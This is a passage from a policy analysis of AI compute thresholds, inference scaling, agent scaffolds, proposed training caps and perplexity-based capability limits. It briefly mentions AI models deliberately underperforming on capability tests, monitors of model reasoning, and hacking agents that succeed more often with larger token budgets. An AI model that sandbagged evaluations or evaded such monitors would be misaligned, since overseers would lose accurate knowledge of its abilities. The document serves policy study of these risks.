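| 10 times a year (Ho's best guess) | 10^23 | 10^21 |
| 50 times a year (Ho's high end) | 4 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^18 |

The EU adopted its threshold in 2024, so the two-year column roughly describes the present. At Ho's central rate, an ability that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2024 now needs about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at that level, and presumes systemic risk at a level a hundred times higher.

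The four-year column deserves less trust. Its last figure implies that a single A100 chip could train the model in an hour and a half, which is hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart and are not very different in design. Ho notes that a tenfold annual rate would imply a millionfold gain between them, which he thinks "seems crazy".

One explanation for the measured gains also gives defenders of thresholds a partial reply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains to a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. Ho reports that, in the study's experiments, the design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Two changes of this kind account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that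 pattern holds, a developer with little compute gets only a small part of the benefit, and the fall in the table should slow as the numbers get smaller. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolated from there to 10^23. It also left out improvements in data, which Ho suspects explain much of the progress.

Lowering the threshold in response to this progress would keep it tied to a fixed level of ability, but Heim and Koessler warn that it would also cover start-ups and academics who can barely afford to comply, and give regulators many more developers to oversee. They think the threshold should never need to fall faster than algorithms improve. It can fall more slowly, or even rise, if society learns to cope with a given ability, for instance because defenders use the same models to fix software.

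They also mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest training run to date. The largest runs are growing fivefold a year, so this threshold would rise 25-fold in two years. A threshold that tracked the compute needed for a fixed level of ability would fall 100-fold over the same period at Ho's central rate. Both rules are defensible, but if two regulators started from the same threshold and each applied a different one, their thresholds would differ by a factor of 2,500 after two years.

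Lowering the threshold also works only up to a point. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and warns that developers could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. It argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

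### Borrowed ability

A developer can also use less compute by building on a model someone else has trained. Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher", can save most of the compute. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Since the EU does not count the teacher's compute, such a student could fall far below its threshold. Merging existing models takes even less compute. Ball describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI combined open models through trial and selection. The result beat each of its components on benchmarks and required very little new computation.

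Compute thresholds can still give some early warning. A student model needs a teacher model to learn from, so a new ability will often have appeared first in a model that crossed the threshold and was tested. Regulators would then know that the ability exists, but they would know much less about who has copied it or whether the copy kept the original's safeguards.

Lawmakers have tried to close this gap. Pistillo and colleagues record that SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for fine-tuned versions of covered models, which required at least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. A merged or distilled model could fall far below both thresholds. Transformer favours a different approach from versions of the same bill, which extended the rules to any model about as capable as those above the threshold, though it calls this "a bit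 of a fudge" because someone has to test a model to know whether it qualifies.

Specialised biology models are a harder case for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler report that these models generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. Researchers have not established good scaling laws for them. A threshold low enough to cover these models would apply to a great many laboratories, and Heim and Koessler are unsure whether one makes sense.

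### Harms that compute does not sort

Heim and Koessler say plainly that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. Bias in hiring, education or public services comes largely from how an organisation uses a model, so they would regulate the use and let the type of application decide which rules apply. They would apply copyright and privacy rules to every general-purpose model, whatever its size, and would keep compute out of negligence claims and criminal law altogether. (Pistillo and colleagues differ a little on negligence. They think a court could treat high training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen harm.)

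Critics and leading defenders of compute thresholds agree that a threshold does not stop an agent from ranking job applicants unfairly. This is a fair complaint against a legislature that passes only a threshold.

### Other ways to choose

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), advises lawmakers to start with a rule's purpose, then ask when a developer will know the relevant figure, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The table compares compute with the main alternatives.

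| Trigger | When the developer knows it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Distilled, merged and unusually efficient models |
| Training cost | Before training, roughly | The same models, and larger runs as chips get cheaper |
| Loss | During and after pre-training | Gains from later training |
| Capability tests | After at least some training | Abilities nobody tested for; deliberate underperformance |
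| Number of users | Mostly after release | Theft, internal use, and dangerous models with few users |

Training cost mostly tracks compute, but a fixed dollar threshold allows more compute as prices fall. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If computation per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the same sum will buy more than 5 × 10^26 after four years. Larger training runs would then fall below the threshold, even as algorithmic progress let developers get more capability from each operation.

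Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, and Bommasani and colleagues call them promising for that reason. But a tester can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Testing also costs money, and Transformer argues that requiring dangerous-capability tests for every new model would crush start-ups in order to examine thousands of models that obviously pose no such risk. A rule based on capability tests would therefore still need a way to decide which models to test.

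The number of users helps estimate how many people an accident could reach. It is little help in judging the risk from a model that a thief could steal before release, and the developer of an open model, which anyone can download, may not know how many people use it. User numbers work better as a second trigger, and the EU lets the Commission consider them when it designates a model below 10^25 FLOP.

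Loss has attracted the most recent interest. OpenAI proposed it in November as a basis for shared safety standards, and it has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects gains in pre-training efficiency. But it would have been a poor guide between 2023 and 2025, when a loss threshold would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as near equals. The reason, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains, is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies also measure loss on different data, so a loss of 0.8 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.8 at another.

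"Effective compute" adjusts the original measure by multiplying the compute used by the gain in efficiency. A training run of 10^24 FLOP using methods ten times as efficient as a reference model's would count as 10^25 FLOP. This would keep a threshold from becoming outdated as methods improve, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure the efficiency gain, and the figure could reveal a company's technical secrets. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for companies' internal use but advise regulators against using it for now.

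Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first screen and should not be the only test. They add that a law should let regulators replace the measure as well as update the threshold, which the EU's law partly allows and California's does not.

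## How much of an agent's capability is added after training?

Even a perfect measure of training compute would describe a model only as it was when training ended. A company can then run the model for longer, give it better tools or connect it to data its developer never had, and the resulting agent may do things the model could not do in the developer's tests. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" because they do not come from a better base model.

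Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish three kinds of capability gain after training. Inference gain comes from using more compute while the model runs. Systems gain comes from what a company builds around the model, such as tools, prompts and scaffolds that coordinate several copies of it. They also count fine-tuning for a narrow task as systems gain, although EU law treats it as training. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers lack, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Many agents combine these gains. For example, an agent that looks for software flaws needs tools for reading and running code, plus enough inference compute to test many possible exploits.

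A training-compute threshold covers the models behind nearly all dangerous agents if little capability is added after training. But if the gains after training are large, an agent built on a model far below the threshold could be as capable as the ones the law was meant to cover.

### Running a model for longer

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes an example of inference gain in the game of Go. The best human players rate in the low 3,000s on the Elo scale. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 3,055 when its network picked moves without search. With the same training compute, it reached 5,185 when a search ran the network thousands of times to evaluate possible continuations.

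In a language model, the extra compute usually goes into longer reasoning before an answer. An agent can also spend it on more rounds of acting, reading the result and correcting mistakes. This worked poorly until developers began training models to reason in late 2024, so part of the gain comes from training. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77%. Some of that gain came from longer reasoning and some from extra training. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so the compute counted under a threshold that includes all training would rise by less than 10%.

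Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that performance gains from inference compute weaken thresholds based on training compute. He cites an estimate that using ten times more inference compute improves performance as much as using three to ten times more pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, might then match one trained with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, by using 10,000 times as much inference compute.

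Using ten thousand times as much inference compute would be ruinously expensive for a product with a million customers, but not for a single task. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section needs about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP for a million-token job. Ten thousand times that is 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1/4,500 of the model's training compute. Seven or eight A100 chips could perform that much computation in a week at top speed. Ord therefore worries most about someone who needs high performance on a few tasks, such as acquiring information about biological weapons.

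He does not conclude that lawmakers should abandon thresholds. Inference scaling often reaches a plateau beyond which more compute doesn't help, and models trained with more compute can use extra inference too.

### The price of a tenfold shortfall in training

In August 2026 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty built on training caps, published a test of Ord's argument, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). The paper grouped public benchmark results by the model's training compute and the number of tokens it used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with more tokens, but by less and less, until they levelled off. At any token budget, models with more training compute scored higher.

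Models with more training compute may also be newer or have better data, and the grouping does not separate these effects. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so they make a fairer comparison. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher at every budget. Extra tokens helped it about five times as much as the smaller model on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service.

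Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform equally well. The figures given for this estimate imply a smaller increase. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

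The token counts appear to be totals for the whole test. If so, they average about 8,100 and 560 tokens per question across 198 questions, and even the higher figure is not a large amount of reasoning. Smaller models tend to use fewer FLOP per token, so the gap in compute is probably narrower than the gap in tokens.

Ord's example substitutes four orders of magnitude of inference compute for three of training compute, or 1.33 orders of inference per order of training. He and Ruiloba Portilla nearly agree on that rate but disagree about how far a developer can keep substituting one for the other. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus are some evidence against a jump from 10^24 to 10^27, but notes that newer models can usually use more tokens before they level off. The data are limited, the training compute of most closed models is an estimate, and the analysis leaves out repeated attempts at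 the same question.

Developers can also turn inference gains into training gains by having a model reason at length, training a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeating the process. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Ord had seen no laboratory do it successfully with language models by October 2025, but Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, which makes the answers used for training much cheaper to generate. EU law counts the compute used for privately generated training text, so some of this compute would count toward its threshold.

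### Bigger budgets for hacking agents

Performance seems to plateau at a larger budget for agents than for exam questions. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported on agents given far larger budgets than testers normally allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, and a tool condensed the agent's history to fit the model's context. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

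Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds four points, the next four points require another 10 million tokens and the four after that require another 20 million. The dollar cost was still modest. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

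AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. This matters for capability thresholds as much as for compute thresholds, because a developer who tests only at the lower budget could accurately report that an agent manages two-hour tasks, and a customer could then pay for the larger budget and have it manage tasks that take a person nearly two working days.

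Other kinds of task gain less from extra inference compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models token budgets well above the published norm. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, though they used only 12 problems. Raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical answers. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

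### Trying again

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to repeat the task. If an agent has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that has a 20% chance of success on each attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10). At AISI's average of $10 a run, those ten attempts would cost about $100. If the chance per attempt is 2%, ten attempts give only an 18% chance of at least one success, and reaching 89% takes about 110 attempts. Repetition doesn't help if the chance per attempt is zero.

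Repeated attempts at a task are often not independent. Ten attempts raise an agent's score on a set of tasks from 20% to 89% if it has an independent one-in-five chance of solving each task on every attempt, but leave it at 20% if it solves the same fifth of the tasks every time. Real agents fall between these cases because every copy of a model has the same gaps in its knowledge. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit as many answers as they liked within a run. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

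They also compared one long run with ten separate short runs, each given a tenth of the tokens, and counted a success in any of the ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the average score rose from 42% with one long run to 61% with ten short ones. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and the three newest models in that comparison did worse with the short runs. These figures combine the benefit of starting afresh with the disadvantage of stopping early.

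The formula also applies only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. Without a checker, an agent that picks one of its ten answers at random is right 20% of the time. If a checker accepts every right answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%, and further attempts cannot raise that figure. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not.

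Repeated attempts suit hacking unusually well because running an exploit shows whether it works. But a failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder. Many office tasks allow no second try, so an agent that files nine wrong expense claims before the right one has failed.

### One model in several scaffolds

Goemans and colleagues think that most products built on frontier models add little to what the models can do. Their main exception is Big Sleep, a Google agent that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maintainers.

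Several recent studies keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) use versions of SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve web research and reading files. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four on tau-bench, a customer-service test. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products with the plain scaffolds it normally uses.

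| Study | Model and test | Result of changing the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* | Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% in a standard scaffold, 55.4% in Claude Code |
| *Coding Agents Have Converged* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench | 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds |
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7, GAIA Level 2 | 28 points between the best and worst of three |
| *The Double Measurement Confound* | GPT-4o, tau-bench | 40.0% to 66.7% across four scaffolds |
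| METR | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, time horizon | No significant difference |

Some of these gaps are partly noise. The tau-bench study used 15 tasks, and repeating one run of another model with identical settings moved the score from 73% to 87%. On SWE-bench, resubmitting the same scaffold with the same model typically shifted the score by about five points. Starace's simplest scaffold had a different set of web tools from the other two, so the 28 points reflect the tools as well as how the scaffold organises the work.

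A wide spread can also mean only that some scaffolds are bad. Regulators need to know how much an outsider can add to the ability that the developer found in its own tests, and METR's result is reassuring on that point. Anthropic and OpenAI tuned Claude Code and Codex for their own models, yet Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in only about half of resampled comparisons (50.7%), and Codex beat METR's other scaffold in just 14.5%. METR points out that these products are designed for a person to check in on the work, which its tests do not allow. Both models are also more than a year old. But *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, similarly concludes that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can nearly match a full-featured one. Most of the gain in coding seems to come from having a competent loop and tools at all.

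On unfamiliar tasks, testing a model with a simple scaffold can still greatly understate its capability. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test in which agents have to work out the rules of new games without instructions, using a deliberately simple scaffold. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a score of 38.3% after the company let its model keep its earlier reasoning and condense older history. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts results from either kind of scaffold.

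The evidence is against using a standard allowance for capability added after training, such as adding ten points to every test score. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific work in both Claude Code and Codex, and found that the same scaffold helped some models and hurt others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score, so an unchanged average could conceal a new dangerous ability. The effect also does not clearly shrink as models improve. Starace predicted that it would, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found larger effects on weaker models, but Opus 4.7 had the widest gap at the harder level, while GPT-5.5's gap was about six points.

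### Data and equipment the developer lacks

Asset gain is the hardest of the three to measure because the assets are usually secret. Goemans and colleagues cite undisclosed software flaws, data on enhanced pathogens and classified knowledge of weapons as examples. A developer without access to these assets cannot test what its model would do with them.

Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, for the finding that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. That work predates reasoning models and most of today's agents. The gain applies to tasks that suit the data and does not make a model a thousand times better in general. Few organisations hold such data, and many of those that do are governments, whereas anyone can copy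 a published scaffold.

### How far a model below the threshold can rise

DeepSeek's R1 shows that a compute threshold can miss a capable model. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts R1's training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and notes that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Efficient training explains part of this result, so not all of it is a gain from inference. Goemans and colleagues cite a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters, which performed on a par with o3-mini once researchers had it combine and refine many of its own attempts.

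The GPQA figures allow a rough estimate of how many extra tokens a model needs to make up for less training compute. If each order of magnitude less training compute requires 1.16 orders of magnitude more tokens, a model trained with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would need about 3.4 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10^25. A model trained with 10^24 would need 14 times as many. One trained with 10^23 would need about 200 times as many if the rate held that far, which the plateaus make doubtful. A tenfold shortfall in training compute therefore looks recoverable on questions with checkable answers, but Ord's thousandfold figure is still an extrapolation.

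Beyond that, the base model sets the limit. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that AISI uses as a test, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, but a large budget alone was not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the 100-million-token limit, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which ran hacking agents on several simulated networks, also found that the choice of model mattered most.

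Coding results show the same pattern, but less strongly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that one scaffold's score on SWE-bench rose from 49.0% to 73.2% when Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three different scaffolds running Opus 4 or its successor, Opus 4.5, scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* fitted a statistical model to a larger set of results and found a range of 48 points between AI models and 38 between scaffolds, so the two effects were similar in size.

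Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model constrains what a scaffold or a bigger budget can achieve, and that Big Sleep and other famous cases used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that improvements outside the model let more people reach a given dangerous ability, even if the highest ability remains limited to frontier models. They would keep rules for models and add others for systems, companies and cloud providers.

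Ord suggests changing the threshold to cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose developer has trained it to use long reasoning. He concedes that this would make the threshold less clear. Reasoning training is now so common that the lower figure would probably become the real threshold for most new models, and the law would then cover far more developers than lawmakers intended.

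## What would a capability ceiling limit, and could it be enforced?

If companies can add so much to a model after training, one response is to stop anyone from building the most capable base models. No law does this yet. Researchers have drafted treaties that would cap training compute, and in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each called for limits tied to what a model can do.

### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

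*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest of the treaties. Its authors belong to the MIRI team that later tested Ord's argument about inference. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

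The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would be about six times the limit. A company could legally train a model of about 11 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens.

Existing models would stay in use, so a company could keep improving an old one. *How to Catch a GPU* lists a further limit in the treaty that addresses this, a ban on post-training (everything after the first long run on text, such as reinforcement learning) above 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 would have exceeded this limit, because a fifth of its training compute, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, went to post-training.

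Scher and colleagues chose low limits partly because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. They note that strong models of 2025 were trained with only slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, and that better algorithms will make the same compute go further by the time any treaty takes effect. Because of this algorithmic progress, they would also ban some research into AI algorithms and check compliance through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. The ban may be the most intrusive part of the plan, since it extends regulation from what companies may build to what scientists may study.

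### Why the numbers differ a thousandfold

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments halt training above a chosen limit. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) propose bans at a compute threshold a thousand times higher than the MIRI team's. The table uses the figures compiled in *How to Catch a GPU*.

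| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring from | Ban on computing speed above | Licence or monitoring of speed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

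(The second row is firmer than its source. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling, and one that would trigger closer scrutiny.)

Much of the gap comes from how each ban's threshold compares with the compute used to train existing models. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP and have been growing about fivefold a year, a rate at which growing from 10^26 to 10^27 takes roughly 17 months. A ban at 10^27 would allow training runs as large as today's but stop growth soon after. A ban at 10^24 would stop anyone from repeating the training of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which used 38 times that much compute.

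The proposals also place different amounts of trust in regulators. Miotti and Aguirre would license training runs between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, so an official could refuse a run that looked dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, regulators would be licensing very large runs without being able to check that the resulting models are aligned.

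Algorithmic progress would weaken a fixed compute cap over time. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, or a thousandfold in three years. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP that took effect now and never changed would, by the end of 2029, allow models as capable as those that 10^27 FLOP can produce today. At the older estimate, in which the compute needed halves every eight months, this would take between six and seven years.

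Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the cap as methods improve. The panel would run a broad set of capability tests and could lower the cap when a model reached a given score with less compute than any before it. They reject using such tests as the ceiling itself, because a test for known dangers cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of.

### Checking a cap on training

Restricting how AI models are trained is much easier than restricting how they are used. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. People can also copy a model's files, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. A treaty that took effect only after a dangerous model existed would therefore have to require monitoring of even small clusters indefinitely.

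To enforce a cap before training, inspectors would have to track new chips, monitor the ones they know about and find any that are hidden. Tracking new chips is the easiest of these tasks because so few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a few sites.

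For chips in declared data centres, the proposals combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the work the operator claims to have done. Some of these methods are still prototypes. If the two sides did not trust the methods, each could switch off its chips and let the other confirm it, but that would also end the legitimate use of existing models.

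The 10^24 FLOP cap would be hardest to enforce on hidden chips. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in any one place outside a monitored site. That limit is low enough for the cap, since 16 H100s at half their top speed would take about four years to reach it. But *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders can reliably spot a facility only when it has around 10,000 such chips, more than 600 times the limit. A facility of that size could reach the cap in less than three days.

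Below that size, a data centre looks increasingly like an ordinary commercial building. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. More work would account for many of the rest, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million could remain untraced. These figures come from public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. If every new chip went straight to a monitored facility, the hidden stock could not grow, so the search would be a task for the treaty's first years.

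Enforcement could still weaken over time. *The Closing Window* describes chips spreading to countries that refuse inspection, training methods that let separate small sites work together, and better algorithms that let small clusters train dangerous models. Bans on research might slow the algorithmic progress, but they would work less well once AI systems could do the research themselves. A single public release of a dangerous model would undo much of the regime, because anyone with a few chips could run it. The paper's main argument for tracking chips now is that there may be no clear warning before enforcement becomes impossible.

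Some of these obstacles are political, and states have overcome similar ones before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. However, AI models, unlike missiles, can be copied onto a disk, and civilian businesses depend on them.

### Limits based on perplexity

A capability ceiling would remove the need to guess what a given amount of compute can produce. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity expresses a model's loss as a number of equally likely choices.

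Suppose a model reads "The meeting starts at" and the next three tokens are "half", "past" and "nine". Before seeing each one, the model gave it a probability of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. Then:

perplexity = e^loss = e^1.39 ≈ 4

On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI's published losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of roughly 2. He does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

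Under his proposal, developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, expanded on this eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and those limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, so a threshold would act as a ceiling for as long as nobody could build the safeguards.

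Neither document gives a number for the first limit. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki's proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the second essay gives governments no specific role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to set the limits, with public agencies or licensed testers able to block a model's training or release.

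### Why companies' scores do not compare

Two companies can build models that predict text equally well but report different perplexities because they split text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model gave the phrase "half past nine" a probability of 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/64. Suppose a second company's model gives the phrase the same probability but splits it into six tokens. Averaged over twice as many tokens, the loss falls by half, to 0.69, and the perplexity falls from 4 to 2. A rule prohibiting models with a perplexity below 3 would block the second model and allow the first, although they predict the phrase equally well.

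Measuring uncertainty per byte of text would fix this, because the number of bytes does not depend on the tokens. "Half past nine" takes up 14 bytes, and a probability of 1/64 is 6 bits of uncertainty, so both models would score about 0.43 bits per byte.

The choice of test text is harder to standardise. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which suits a model trained on a lot of code. Outsiders cannot use that code to check the figures, but Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI let Microsoft test its MAI-2 Base model on it, and Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819. Microsoft also uses OpenAI's tokens, so the two companies' scores are directly comparable. A regulator could do something similar by running every company's model on a secret test set, but it would need access to the base models and a way to keep the test text out of their training data.

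Even if scores were perfectly comparable, developers could get around a limit on loss, because loss doesn't measure gains made after pre-training. A developer could stop at the agreed loss and keep improving the product through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy.

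The spacing of the limits is also a problem. Text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum perplexity, smaller improvements will bring larger gains in intelligence. Limits set at equal steps of, say, 0.05 would then allow a bigger jump in ability at each step, with the biggest jumps coming when models are most dangerous.

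### A speed limit, and rules that companies set themselves

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft in the US Congress. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

A limit on pace would still need a measure of capability, and loss is one possible measure. Under a rule that held OpenAI to its pace before 2026, its loss would fall one-seventh as fast. Most of the draft's provisions would take 18 months to start. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would fall by another 0.23 in that time, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. That rate may not last, but the growth could happen before the power to control it takes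 effect.

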